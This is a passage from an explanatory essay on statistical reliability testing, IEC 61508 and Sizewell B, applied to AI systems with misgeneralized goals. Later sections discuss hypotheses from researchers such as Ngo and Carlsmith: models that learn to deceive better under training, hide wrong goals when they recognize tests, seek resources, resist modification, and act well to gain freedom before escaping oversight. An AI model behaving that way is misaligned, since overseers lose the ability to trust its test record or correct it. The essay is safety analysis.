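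One of the main difficulties with systematic faults is that nobody can predict what will trigger them. This method does not require testers to know the trigger region T, because each demand they draw from the operational profile falls in T with probability p. If one level in ten thousand has a misplaced coin, 1,000 random tests would miss the agent's fault about 90 per cent of the time, but 46,000 would miss it about 1 per cent of the time.

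The method also does not depend on whether the fault is deterministic. When a language model samples its replies at random, p is the sum of Q(x) f(x) over all inputs, and the outcomes stay independent because the model samples afresh for each demand.

### The table in Annex D

Although IEC 61508 grades software by its development process, it also recommends statistical testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4. Annex D of Part 7 shows how much failure-free experience a developer needs to claim each SIL for existing software. The annex is informative, so developers do not have to follow it. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table with the following figures.

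| Level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |

The multipliers 3 and 4.6 come from the formula. The hours apply to functions in continuous use, which engineers model with the Poisson process, a continuous-time version of the Bernoulli process. After t failure-free hours, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/t or 4.6/t.

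The table's SIL 1 entry for 99 per cent confidence must be a misprint. It gives 4.6 × 10⁵ hours, less than the 3 × 10⁶ hours given for 95 per cent, but higher confidence requires more testing. The formula gives 4.6 × 10⁶ hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) has the same corrected figure in its own table, for a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour.

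The table is also stricter than necessary for a developer who only needs to show that a pfd falls within a SIL's range. SIL 2 covers pfds from 10⁻³ to 10⁻², and 3,000 failure-free demands show that the pfd is below 10⁻³, the stricter end. Three hundred would be enough to show that it is below 10⁻². Littlewood and Strigini object instead that the table presents two-sided confidence intervals when users only want to know that p is not too high. But the table's numbers are those of the one-sided bound, since a two-sided interval at 95 per cent would need a multiplier of about 3.7 rather than 3.

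Ladkin and Littlewood's larger concern is that developers use the table without checking whether the model applies. Assessors had told them of clients who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and claim a SIL. The third edition of Part 7 may help because, according to the IEC (2026) catalogue entry, it revises Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples.

### The protection system at Sizewell B

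The best-known application of these methods is at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code and has a much simpler hard-wired backup. The primary system originally had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood recounts that assessors had evidence from the development process, extensive tests and the largest static analysis of its kind yet attempted. This analysis examined the code without running it, but could not handle some of the more complex parts. The assessors agreed that the evidence supported a pfd of 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant then showed that 10⁻³ was good enough.

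At that stage the figure came from expert judgement. Engineers had tested the software intensively, but not with a representative sample of real demands, so nobody could apply the formula. They did the statistical testing after the plant had its licence. Demonstrating a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99 per cent confidence requires about 4,600 failure-free demands. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands, the size required for 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2022 that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the required 10⁻³ with high confidence.

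Sizewell B is good evidence that engineers can sometimes quantify systematic failures, but it was a favourable case. The system had one well-defined job, engineers could simulate the demands on it, and the reliability target was modest because the station had other protections.

### Why testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹ per hour

The target for airliner flight controls is much more demanding, at about 10⁻⁹ per hour for the most serious failures. Demonstrating this at 95 per cent confidence would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy.

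Butler and Finelli make a similar calculation for a system whose permitted probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. If the system reads its sensors ten times a second, it handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so the permitted probability of failure per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. The mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

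Systems that are rarely used need much less testing, because the amount required depends on the number of demands rather than the number of years in service. Butler and Finelli show that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the flight-control system needs over a million years of testing, but a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days to meet the same target. They don't think this helps much in practice, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers need time to check the answers.

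Littlewood shows why correcting each fault found and projecting the improvement forward soon becomes an unproductive way to reach a demanding reliability target. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 1,054 seconds after 130. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves reliability less. In a large set of IBM problem reports that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults in each of nine products would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

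The latest correction may also have introduced a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the corrected program as new and count only its failure-free record since the correction. This advice seems even more appropriate for a neural network, because developers can't trace in detail what retraining changed.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their 1993 paper on these limits. They had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, although other writers had credited them with one, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the developers can afford. Faster computers had already made it possible to simulate far more demands, but as the number of tests increases, more of the remaining doubt concerns whether the simulation is faithful and whether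 the testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

AI developers are in a similar position. They can run many copies of a network in parallel, often more cheaply than avionics engineers can simulate flights, so they may be able to achieve a large n. They will have more trouble showing that the test inputs resemble those in use and that the testers noticed every failure.

### The objections of Daniels and Tudor

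Daniels and Tudor accept that testers can usually classify a program run as a success or a failure, but they deny that the probability of success normally stays the same from one run to the next.

Their first example is a program that adds one to a stored counter every time it runs. The counter holds values up to 65,535 and then returns to zero, which makes the program give a wrong output. A tester could observe 65,535 successes, from which the formula would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ at 95 per cent confidence, but the next run would fail.

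Ladkin agrees that these runs are not a Bernoulli process and replies that nobody competent would treat them as one. The tester has to define a trial, including its starting state, and then show that earlier trials do not affect later ones. Programmers commonly ensure this by resetting the memory before each calculation. Littlewood and Strigini add that they had already explained how to handle stored state in their 1997 work for the European Space Agency.

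Resetting is not always possible, because some functions need a memory. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss one that reacts when a temperature rises too fast, which it can detect only by comparing several readings. They treat the whole sequence of readings up to the next reset as a single input. If the program with the counter runs without a reset until it fails, its 65,535 successes are only part of one trial, and a tester who recognized this would conclude very little from them. A conversation with a chatbot could also count as one trial if the chatbot retains nothing afterward. If an AI agent saves notes for its later tasks, its tasks are no longer independent, and the tester needs a longer trial or a more complicated statistical model.

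Daniels and Tudor also give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin replies that the date is an input to this program, and that a record of past dates gives no grounds for confidence about future dates, which are all new inputs. Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake not to sample the dates on which a system will run. Testers could avoid this mistake by setting the program's clock to dates drawn at random from the four-year cycle. About 4,400 draws would give them a 95 per cent chance of including 29 February.

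These replies are convincing once somebody has noticed that the date matters. But Daniels and Tudor also argue that identifying everything a program depends on is very difficult, and Ladkin concedes that this is a practical problem. In one experiment, a team jammed GPS signals in part of the North Sea and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on it for timing. Ladkin concludes that developers of safety-critical systems must understand exactly what their software takes as input.

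That standard is hard for a neural network to meet. The CoinRun developers knew that their agent received images of the level, but not which features of those images would determine its behaviour. Taking test demands from live use would partly solve the problem, because conditions that nobody has noticed would then vary in the tests as they do in service, but it would not help with conditions that have yet to occur.

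Daniels and Tudor also point to hidden features. Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that users could open with an elaborate series of keystrokes, and software that enters such a mode by accident stops doing its job. Ladkin sees no special difficulty if the triggering sequence comes up by chance, since these failures count toward p like any others, but accepts that modelling becomes difficult if it does not. This concession is significant because Daniels and Tudor also worry about triggers planted by attackers. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it at will, however small the p that testers measured among ordinary users.

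In their last example, Daniels and Tudor doubt that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, although both produce the same number of hours of experience. Ladkin thinks the two are equivalent if one counts trials instead of hours. That is right when every trial starts afresh. But Daniels and Tudor have a point when errors build up during a run, because a million one-hour runs would not reveal a fault that takes two hours to appear. Testers of an AI agent that works unattended for a day would therefore need trials that last a day.

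The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor call the use of the Bernoulli model "fundamentally flawed", but accept that its assumptions might hold for a simple software interlock with no stored state. Ladkin agrees that nobody should take numbers from Annex D without further analysis. Most of Daniels and Tudor's examples show people applying the model badly, which is a reason to apply it carefully. The problem of unrecognized inputs is harder to dismiss, because even careful testers may not know that they have missed one.

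Ladkin also describes what engineers would lose by giving up on statistics. A colleague's company makes sensors whose software has not caused a failure in decades. The developers wrote it before the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so it does not comply with that edition's development requirements. If only the development process counts, the company must replace software that has an excellent record with new software that has almost none.

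### A detector for runway signs

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies the same reasoning to neural networks. For a network that always gives the same output for the same input, Pai defines the probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. This is the earlier formula for the pfd, with those inputs as the trigger region. Pai also proves that, for a network that sorts inputs into two classes, this probability equals the generalization error, the average rate of mistakes on new data. When machine-learning researchers measure a network's error on a representative test set, they are therefore estimating its probability of failure.

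Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera on the aircraft takes a sequence of 12 images, and a network checks each one for the sign. The system reports a sign if the network detects it in at least six images, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.

The requirement for the network comes from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Losing the warning is a minor failure, because pilots are expected to see the signs for themselves, and aviation rules allow such failures at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Safety assessors allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, because an average flight encounters two signs.

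If the network misses a sign in any one image with probability 0.1, and the images are independent, the probability that the system misses the sign is

Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network gets wrong. The sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted figure. The network could miss the sign in up to about 12.4 per cent of images before the system exceeded its target. A network that is wrong a tenth of the time therefore appears to be good enough for a system that must work 99.98 per cent of the time.

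This result depends heavily on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not, since they are successive views of the same sign from the same moving aircraft. Pai defends the assumption for setting requirements, but insists that engineers must not rely on it when verifying that the finished detector meets them.

Pai describes the worst case, in which the network repeats the same mistake throughout the sequence, but does not calculate how bad it would be. Suppose the network misses every image of one sign in ten, perhaps because of how the paint has faded, and always detects the others. It still misses 10 per cent of images, so it meets the per-image requirement, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

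A misgeneralized goal is likely to produce failures of this kind. The feature that misleads the system usually persists from one step to the next, as the misplaced coin did throughout the agent's run. When all the steps share the same error, averaging over them does not reduce it.

The remedy is to count whole approaches to a sign instead of images. If separate approaches are independent, the formula requires about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign to support a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95 per cent confidence, or 23,000 at 99 per cent. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough to estimate the network's error rate to within 0.012. That is precise enough for a per-image rate of 0.1, but far too coarse to check directly whether the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000.

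### Conditions for trusting the rate

Supporters of statistical testing attach strict conditions to it. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as those in the operating record, and stress that a similar distribution is not enough. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating record probably leaves out maintenance sessions. If a new environment occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail there despite its clean record, even though the old and new distributions differ at only one point.

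They are even stricter about operating systems, where one trial lasts from start-up to shutdown and probably never repeats exactly. They suggest that the record would be valid only if future use consisted of the same sequences. Mathematically, test demands must come from the same distribution as future demands, but they need not be the same demands. Still, it is hard to show that two distributions match when each input is a long and unique sequence, and long sessions with a language model present the same problem. If the distributions do not match, the bound is valid only for the tested distribution, not for the intended use.

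The record also applies to only one version of the software. Daniels and Tudor note that testers must start again after a change unless they can justify keeping the earlier data, and that the reliability claim holds only on the hardware they used. For a language model, the version would include its weights, the operator's instructions, and the tools it can use. A company that updates its model every month has one month to collect each record.

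Finally, Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures. Ladkin explains why by imagining a blind person who draws balls from the urn and guesses their colours. The reports would be half white and half black even if every ball in the urn were white. In testing, a more likely problem is a judge who overlooks some failures. If the judge notices only one in ten, a clean record of n demands shows only that p is below 30/n, rather than 3/n. The judges of the simulated claw mistook hovering for grasping, so even a million favourable ratings from them would have placed no useful limit on how often it failed to grasp the ball.

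## The view that learned goals fail where tests do not sample

A clean test record bounds the failure rate only for inputs distributed like the tests. Engineers who can simulate the demands on a shutdown system may reasonably expect their tests to closely match those demands. Sceptics argue that learned goals are different, because training and testing remove only the wrong goals that cause visible errors in the process. If so, testers are most likely to miss the faults that remain, however many tests they run.

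### How training and testing select hidden faults

Suppose the CoinRun developers notice that their agent ignores misplaced coins, so they scatter the coins and train it again. The agent may now learn to go to the coin, or it may learn to go to any round yellow object, which in these levels is always the coin. Either way, the developers would see no more failures and would stop. Each round removes goals that cause failures on the sampled inputs, so any wrong goal that survives must produce the same behavior as the intended goal on those inputs and different behavior elsewhere.

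Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this view in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if the two have the same optimal policies under every distribution of inputs used in training. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very badly on U. They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues Ũ under new conditions. The method cannot use the reward to distinguish such an agent from one with the intended goal.

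One example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. The two goals give different answers only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the engineer can't label such code reliably.

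The theorem shows that training can produce a wrong goal, but not how likely this is. Langosco and colleagues found that when two goals earn the same reward, real training methods tend to produce the one that is easier to learn. This will sometimes be the intended goal.

A wrong goal can also survive training that occasionally penalizes it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training level "distinguishing" if an agent can do well there by a proxy goal and badly by the true one. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in average reward. Training finds only a policy within some margin ε of the best possible reward, and the agent with the wrong goal falls within that margin when α is no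 larger than ε.

To see how large α has to be in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, and they varied the share of levels where it was elsewhere. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10 per cent. In a similar task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the mouse could learn to seek the dish instead. Having the cheese off the dish in about 1 per cent of levels was enough to prevent that.

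Random testing can detect much rarer faults than training can correct, so it can catch many wrong goals that training leaves in place. The result then depends largely on how developers respond to the failures they find.

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the danger using the oil industry's distinction between evident and hidden failures. An evident failure shows up in normal operation, like a flat tyre on a moving car. A hidden failure is like a flat spare, which the driver may not discover until it is needed. AI developers sometimes place a model in a simulated situation where it has an incentive to deceive them. If it does, they have learned something important. But if they then train the model to pass such tests, they may teach it either to be honest or to deceive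 better, and the second outcome turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

Ngo and colleagues make a similar argument about models that understand how people evaluate them. When supervisors penalize the misbehaviour they catch, they also reward misbehaviour too subtle for them to notice. It is then hard to tell whether a later model behaves better or has only learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

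### What a million clean tests show

The effect of a clean test record depends on how often the tests would have exposed the fault. Let π be the probability, before testing, that the system has a particular fault, such as a wrong goal. Let q be the share of test inputs that fall in the fault's trigger region. For simplicity, assume that the system fails exactly when it has the fault and the input is in this region.

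A system without the fault passes all n tests with certainty. A system with the fault passes only if every test input misses the trigger region, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the fault after a clean record are

π/(1 − π) × (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that π is 0.1 and the system passes a million tests.

| Share of tests in the trigger region (q) | Chance that a faulty system passes every test | Probability of the fault after the tests |
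|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.000045 | 0.000005 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | 0.039 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

If one test in 100,000 would trigger the fault, a clean record almost rules it out. If only one in a hundred million would, a clean record lowers the probability of the fault from 0.1 to about 0.099. If no test of this kind would trigger it, the probability stays at 0.1, even after a billion more tests.

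Now suppose that the trigger region is much more common in use, at one input in a thousand. If the fault exists, the system has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of failing within its first 10,000 uses. Over a million uses, the operator would have about a one in ten chance of seeing roughly a thousand failures. Someone who applied the usual 95 per cent bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is correct only for the test distribution, would expect at most about three.

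The starting value of 0.1 is illustrative. Someone who started with a probability of 0.001 would still be close to 0.001 after the tests if q were 10⁻⁸. Two people who disagreed about π before the tests would therefore still disagree afterward, and would need another kind of evidence to reach agreement.

The same calculation shows how testing selects for hidden faults. Suppose the initial 0.1 probability of a wrong goal consists of 0.09 for wrong goals that one test in 100,000 would expose and 0.01 for wrong goals that no test would expose. After a million clean tests, the total probability of a wrong goal falls from 0.1 to about 0.011. But if the system has a wrong goal, the chance that no test would expose it rises from 10 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

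These figures apply to a model that passes on the first attempt. If it fails and the developers train it until it passes, the result depends on whether the training corrected the goal or hid it. If a third of the visible wrong goals became hidden this way, the probability of a hidden wrong goal would be about 0.04 before the final tests, and those tests would not reduce it.

### Correcting the bound for a changed profile

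When testers know how the inputs in use will differ from the test inputs, they can adjust the bound. Write P(x) for the probability of input x in the tests and Q(x) for its probability in use. As before, f(x) is the probability that the system fails on x. Then

pfd in use = Σ Q(x) f(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] × P(x) f(x)

If S is the largest value of the ratio Q(x)/P(x), the pfd in use is at most S times the pfd in the tests. Multiplying a valid upper bound on the pfd in the tests by S therefore gives a valid upper bound on the pfd in use.

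Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, developed this correction for nuclear protection systems, whose demands fall into classes according to the kind of incident. In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. This gives a 95 per cent confidence bound of about 10⁻³. If the rarest class grows from 0.2 per cent of demands to 10.2 per cent, S is 51 and the bound rises to 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, so the simple correction is somewhat pessimistic, but even the exact bound is about 40 times the original, although the software has not changed.

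The wrong goal's trigger region makes up 10⁻⁸ of the tests and 10⁻³ of the inputs in use, so the ratio S is 10⁵. Multiplying the test bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ by S gives 0.3, which is useless for any safety purpose. If testers also knew that the region made up only a thousandth of use, they could limit its contribution to 10⁻³, which is much lower than 0.3 but still more than 300 times the test bound.

When P(x) is zero for an input that occurs in use, the ratio is infinite and the correction gives no bound, so the system might fail every time it receives that input. The original CoinRun agent encountered such inputs.

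The correction also requires testers to know Q, at least roughly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied what an observer can infer without that knowledge. They assume that an agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that it learned the true effects of its decisions in training. They prove that if the agent is then told that part of its environment will work differently, but not how, an observer who has seen only its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision it might make.

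They get more useful results when the observer knows what will change. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The system's earlier decisions fit two beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease, and these beliefs favour opposite treatments. On a scale where benefits run from 0 to 1, the system's expected advantage for one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. An observer cannot rule out either treatment, because the range includes values both above and below zero. Such predictions are more likely to succeed if the new condition was already common in training.

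All of this assumes that the observer knows the system's goal. If the system has instead learned its own measure of health, which agrees with the intended one at least 90 per cent of the time when the intended measure indicates health, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, the range is −1 to 1, and the system's past behaviour does not help predict its choice.

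### Byrnes and Achiam on high-reliability engineering

Two AI researchers have argued about whether ordinary engineering practice can deal with this problem. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that if AI developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions, "we'll get there". He called rejecting those practices wholesale one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for a specification hundreds of pages long, setting out the required behaviour and acceptable error for each area of application.

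Achiam later explained how developers could use such a specification. In an April 2023 statement reproduced in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, he dismissed general questions, such as how to detect power-seeking, as useless compared with detailed work on the decisions an AI system will actually make. Developers might ask how to stop a system from making ruinous financial decisions, or how to limit the resources it can devote to its own retraining. They would then build datasets and safety constraints for each domain and turn them into training objectives.

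Byrnes (2026) replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, drawing on some experience as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each device was supposed to do and which temperatures, vibrations and loads it would encounter. They also had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. Their tests produced large amounts of data to compare with the models, rather than just a pass or fail, so a discrepancy could reveal something the engineers had overlooked.

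Byrnes doubts that anyone could write a comparable specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a capable person. Much of an AGI's value would come from doing things its developers had not thought of. For example, an AGI might found and run a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how he should run a cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist.

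Byrnes nevertheless considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation. The spacecraft sensor worked in the solar atmosphere even though nobody could test it there, because the engineers understood it well enough to predict what would happen. Byrnes suggests that the specification and tests for an AGI would presumably have to concern its motivation rather than its individual actions, and nobody yet knows how to write or check such a specification.

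The two therefore agree that engineering discipline is valuable but disagree about how much of an AI system's behaviour people can specify in advance. Achiam's approach has had some success with current models. As one commenter on Byrnes's post noted, much of the safety work at AI companies already consists of writing detailed specifications for situations such as requests for medical advice. These specifications work best in situations that developers can foresee, which are also the ones testers can sample.

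Another commenter proposed a more modest aim, such as a 99.99 per cent success rate on a narrow task. In reply, Byrnes distinguished reliability from robustness. A car might be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour, but work only 10 per cent of the time, or never, in cold rain at high speed. Such a car is reliable on the track but not robust to the change in conditions. Byrnes thinks that developers can make language models very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. They have had much less success with robustness, and users still find unusual prompts that get round the models' safeguards.

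Statistical testing measures reliability in this sense. To claim robustness, engineers need a reason to expect their observations to hold when conditions change. For the car, they could use what they know about tyres, brakes and wet roads. They have no equally good theory of what a neural network will do with its learned goal.

### Widening the profile

An obvious remedy is to add tests in the rare conditions, such as driving the car in the rain. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 300 extra tests of the rarest class reduce the corrected bound from 0.051 to about 0.0022. If testers add 300 tests to each of the five classes, the original bound of 10⁻³ holds as long as no class's share of demands grows by more than ten percentage points. Protecting against rare classes can require few extra tests. With 50 very rare classes, five tests of each would add at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to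 support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ at 99 per cent confidence, although this allows for only small increases in how often those classes occur.

Testing each class of situation works when engineers can list the classes. A nuclear plant has a list of incidents that its protection system must handle, but the developers of an AI agent may not know which feature of a situation makes the learned goal differ from the intended one.

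Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to automate the search. They used a second program to find training levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less reward than the best possible policy would, instead of drawing levels at random. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the program selects more of those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. With this method, developers don't have to guess the wrong goal in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε in average reward under any distribution of the available levels.

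In the experiments, the best version prevented goal misgeneralization even when only one training level in 100,000 exposed the wrong goal. But this version calculated regret exactly, which is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. In a harder task with keys and chests, the same search with estimated regret did worse than ordinary random training.

The guarantee also holds only if developers can train the agent in the levels that distinguish the goals and the reward is correct there. When no training level exposed the wrong goal, the search succeeded only if it could alter levels to create ones that did. In the code example, the search might find programs that the model gets wrong, but the engineer would mislabel them. Widening the profile is a good remedy for the CoinRun agent and for any fault that developers can reproduce safely and judge correctly.

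### Gradual progress and greater competence

Another reply is that AI systems improve gradually, so developers can find and correct problems while the stakes are low. Each system would be only slightly more capable than the last, and the ratio S between its test conditions and its conditions of use might stay small.

Byrnes answers with an analogy to nuclear weapons. If physicists feared that a bomb of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere, they would gain little by first testing a bomb with a tenth of that yield, then one with a fifth, because each success would leave the larger explosion untested. The analogy is persuasive for tests that only give a pass or a fail. But smaller explosions could also provide measurements for physicists to compare with their theory, as the spacecraft engineers did with their models. MIRI's essay recounts that Manhattan Project scientists who worried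 about igniting the atmosphere could calculate the risk because they understood the physical laws involved. Similarly, gradual progress is more useful to AI developers if they have a theory of how goals change with capability and can test it against each new model.

Greater competence may make a wrong goal more dangerous, both because a better planner pursues it more effectively and because it finds more plans in which the goal's flaws matter. Ngo and colleagues describe a model that has learned two goals, being honest and making as much money as possible. Suppose that its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. A weak model might never find a plan that exploits the difference. A stronger one considers many more ways of making money, and some of the most profitable may count as honest by its standard but not by ours. The goal has not changed, but the trigger region now includes situations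 that the weaker model handled correctly. A clean record from the weaker model would therefore be little evidence of how the stronger one will behave, even if both faced the same inputs.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about gradual progress. If an AI system behaves well the first time it has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, that is meaningful evidence for its training method, and its developers can use the system to help make its successors safe. But each new system or opportunity requires another leap beyond what has been tested, and the developers still can't recover from a catastrophic mistake.

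### Hidden triggers in ordinary software

Conventional software also fails outside its tested conditions. According to *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002), one of the main problems with reliability testing is that the result is specific to one operational profile. The faults that remain after conventional testing also tend to be hidden ones, because programmers correct the ones that testers find. A leap-year bug, for example, can survive any number of tests on other dates. The probability calculations above do not depend on whether a person wrote the fault or a network learned it.

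This reply is correct about the statistics, but engineers can do more about the problem in conventional software than in neural networks. Bishop's method adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of the code runs under the old and new profiles, and in some cases it gives a maximum failure rate for any change of profile. If a new use relies heavily on a segment that the tests seldom reached, the calculation shows it. The method would not work for a typical neural network, where nearly every input runs the same operations. The counts would barely change between profiles, so the method would leave the old bound almost unchanged even when the network's behaviour had changed completely.

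### Conditions that are unsafe to test

The stronger reason to treat goals separately is that tests leave out the conditions people worry about most, in which an AI system has more power, more autonomy and less oversight. Testers can safely test a system on a misplaced coin or a leap day. But to find out directly whether it would seize control if it could, they would have to give it a real chance to do so.

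Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test a system on safe inputs, then rely on it to behave well on dangerous ones. They may also be unable to create some test conditions at all, such as one in which somebody has factored RSA-2048, a number far too large to factor with present methods. As AI systems become more capable, the set of safe tests shrinks. A system extremely good at manipulation could be dangerous to talk to, and one extremely good at hacking could be dangerous to run on an ordinary computer. In the notation above, P(x) is zero for the dangerous inputs, and it has to be zero for more inputs as systems become more capable.

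Carlsmith doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't commit murder even if they have never given the friend an opportunity, and engineers landed people on the moon without a full rehearsal. An AI system needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, and its developers can study how its behaviour changes when its inputs shift in similar but safer ways. They can run these experiments far faster and more cheaply than psychologists can study people. But confidence about the friend and the moon landing comes from a good understanding of people and physics, and the understanding of AI systems is still incomplete.

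The system may also influence how often the dangerous conditions arise. The valve program can't raise the pressure to 256, so engineers can estimate how often the pressure reaches that level without knowing whether the program has a fault. An AI agent's actions, however, affect what it encounters next. Ngo and colleagues argue that many different goals would give a capable system reason to acquire resources, gain influence and avoid being modified. If the system also understood its own training, it might behave well so that people would trust it and give it more freedom. After deployment, it could work towards conditions in which its wrong goal was easier to pursue.

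In that case, Q depends on the fault. A system with the intended goal might come across an opportunity to escape oversight once in a million tasks, while one with a wrong goal might look for them and find them much more often. If operators estimated Q from systems that behaved well, they would underestimate the ratio S for the system they most needed to worry about. A model that could recognize tests might also hide its goal during them, which would lower q.

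Ngo and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about future systems. But the conditions of use could change in the same direction even if no system sought power. In the same April 2023 discussion, Achiam argued that AI "won't have to take what it is given freely", because companies want it to handle more complex decisions with little or no human oversight. He saw this as a reason to make AI's behaviour in those decisions reliable and well specified. It also means a record collected under close supervision will become less representative as companies remove that supervision.

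A wrong goal need not be catastrophic in these conditions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, another essay by Carlsmith, compares AI systems that have strange motivations with image classifiers. Classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those in training. Carlsmith thinks the same could be true of learned goals. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI systems with strange motivations to turn down opportunities for power.

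## The view that safety should rest on diverse components and guards

The designers of Sizewell B gave its software-based primary protection system a simple hard-wired backup, so the plant could survive a software fault that every test had missed. Some engineers want to treat AI the same way. They would assume that a learned component contains faults, possibly including a wrong goal, and design the rest of the system to keep those faults from causing harm.

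Bloomfield and Rushby make a detailed case for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). Aircraft designers depend mainly on keeping faults out, which requires a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can understand a learned component that well, and that testing cannot compensate when the required failure rate is very low. They would therefore put most of the effort into catching errors before they cause failures (fault tolerance) and into limiting and recovering from the failures that still occur (resilience).

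Bloomfield and Rushby describe the choice in terms of credit. A safety case takes credit for a component if its conclusion depends on that component behaving well. At one extreme, developers could train and test an AI model thoroughly and then take full credit for it, while at the other they could take none and show that the system would be safe whatever the model did. Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs close to the second extreme. Engineers already use similar methods for bought-in software whose development history they cannot check.

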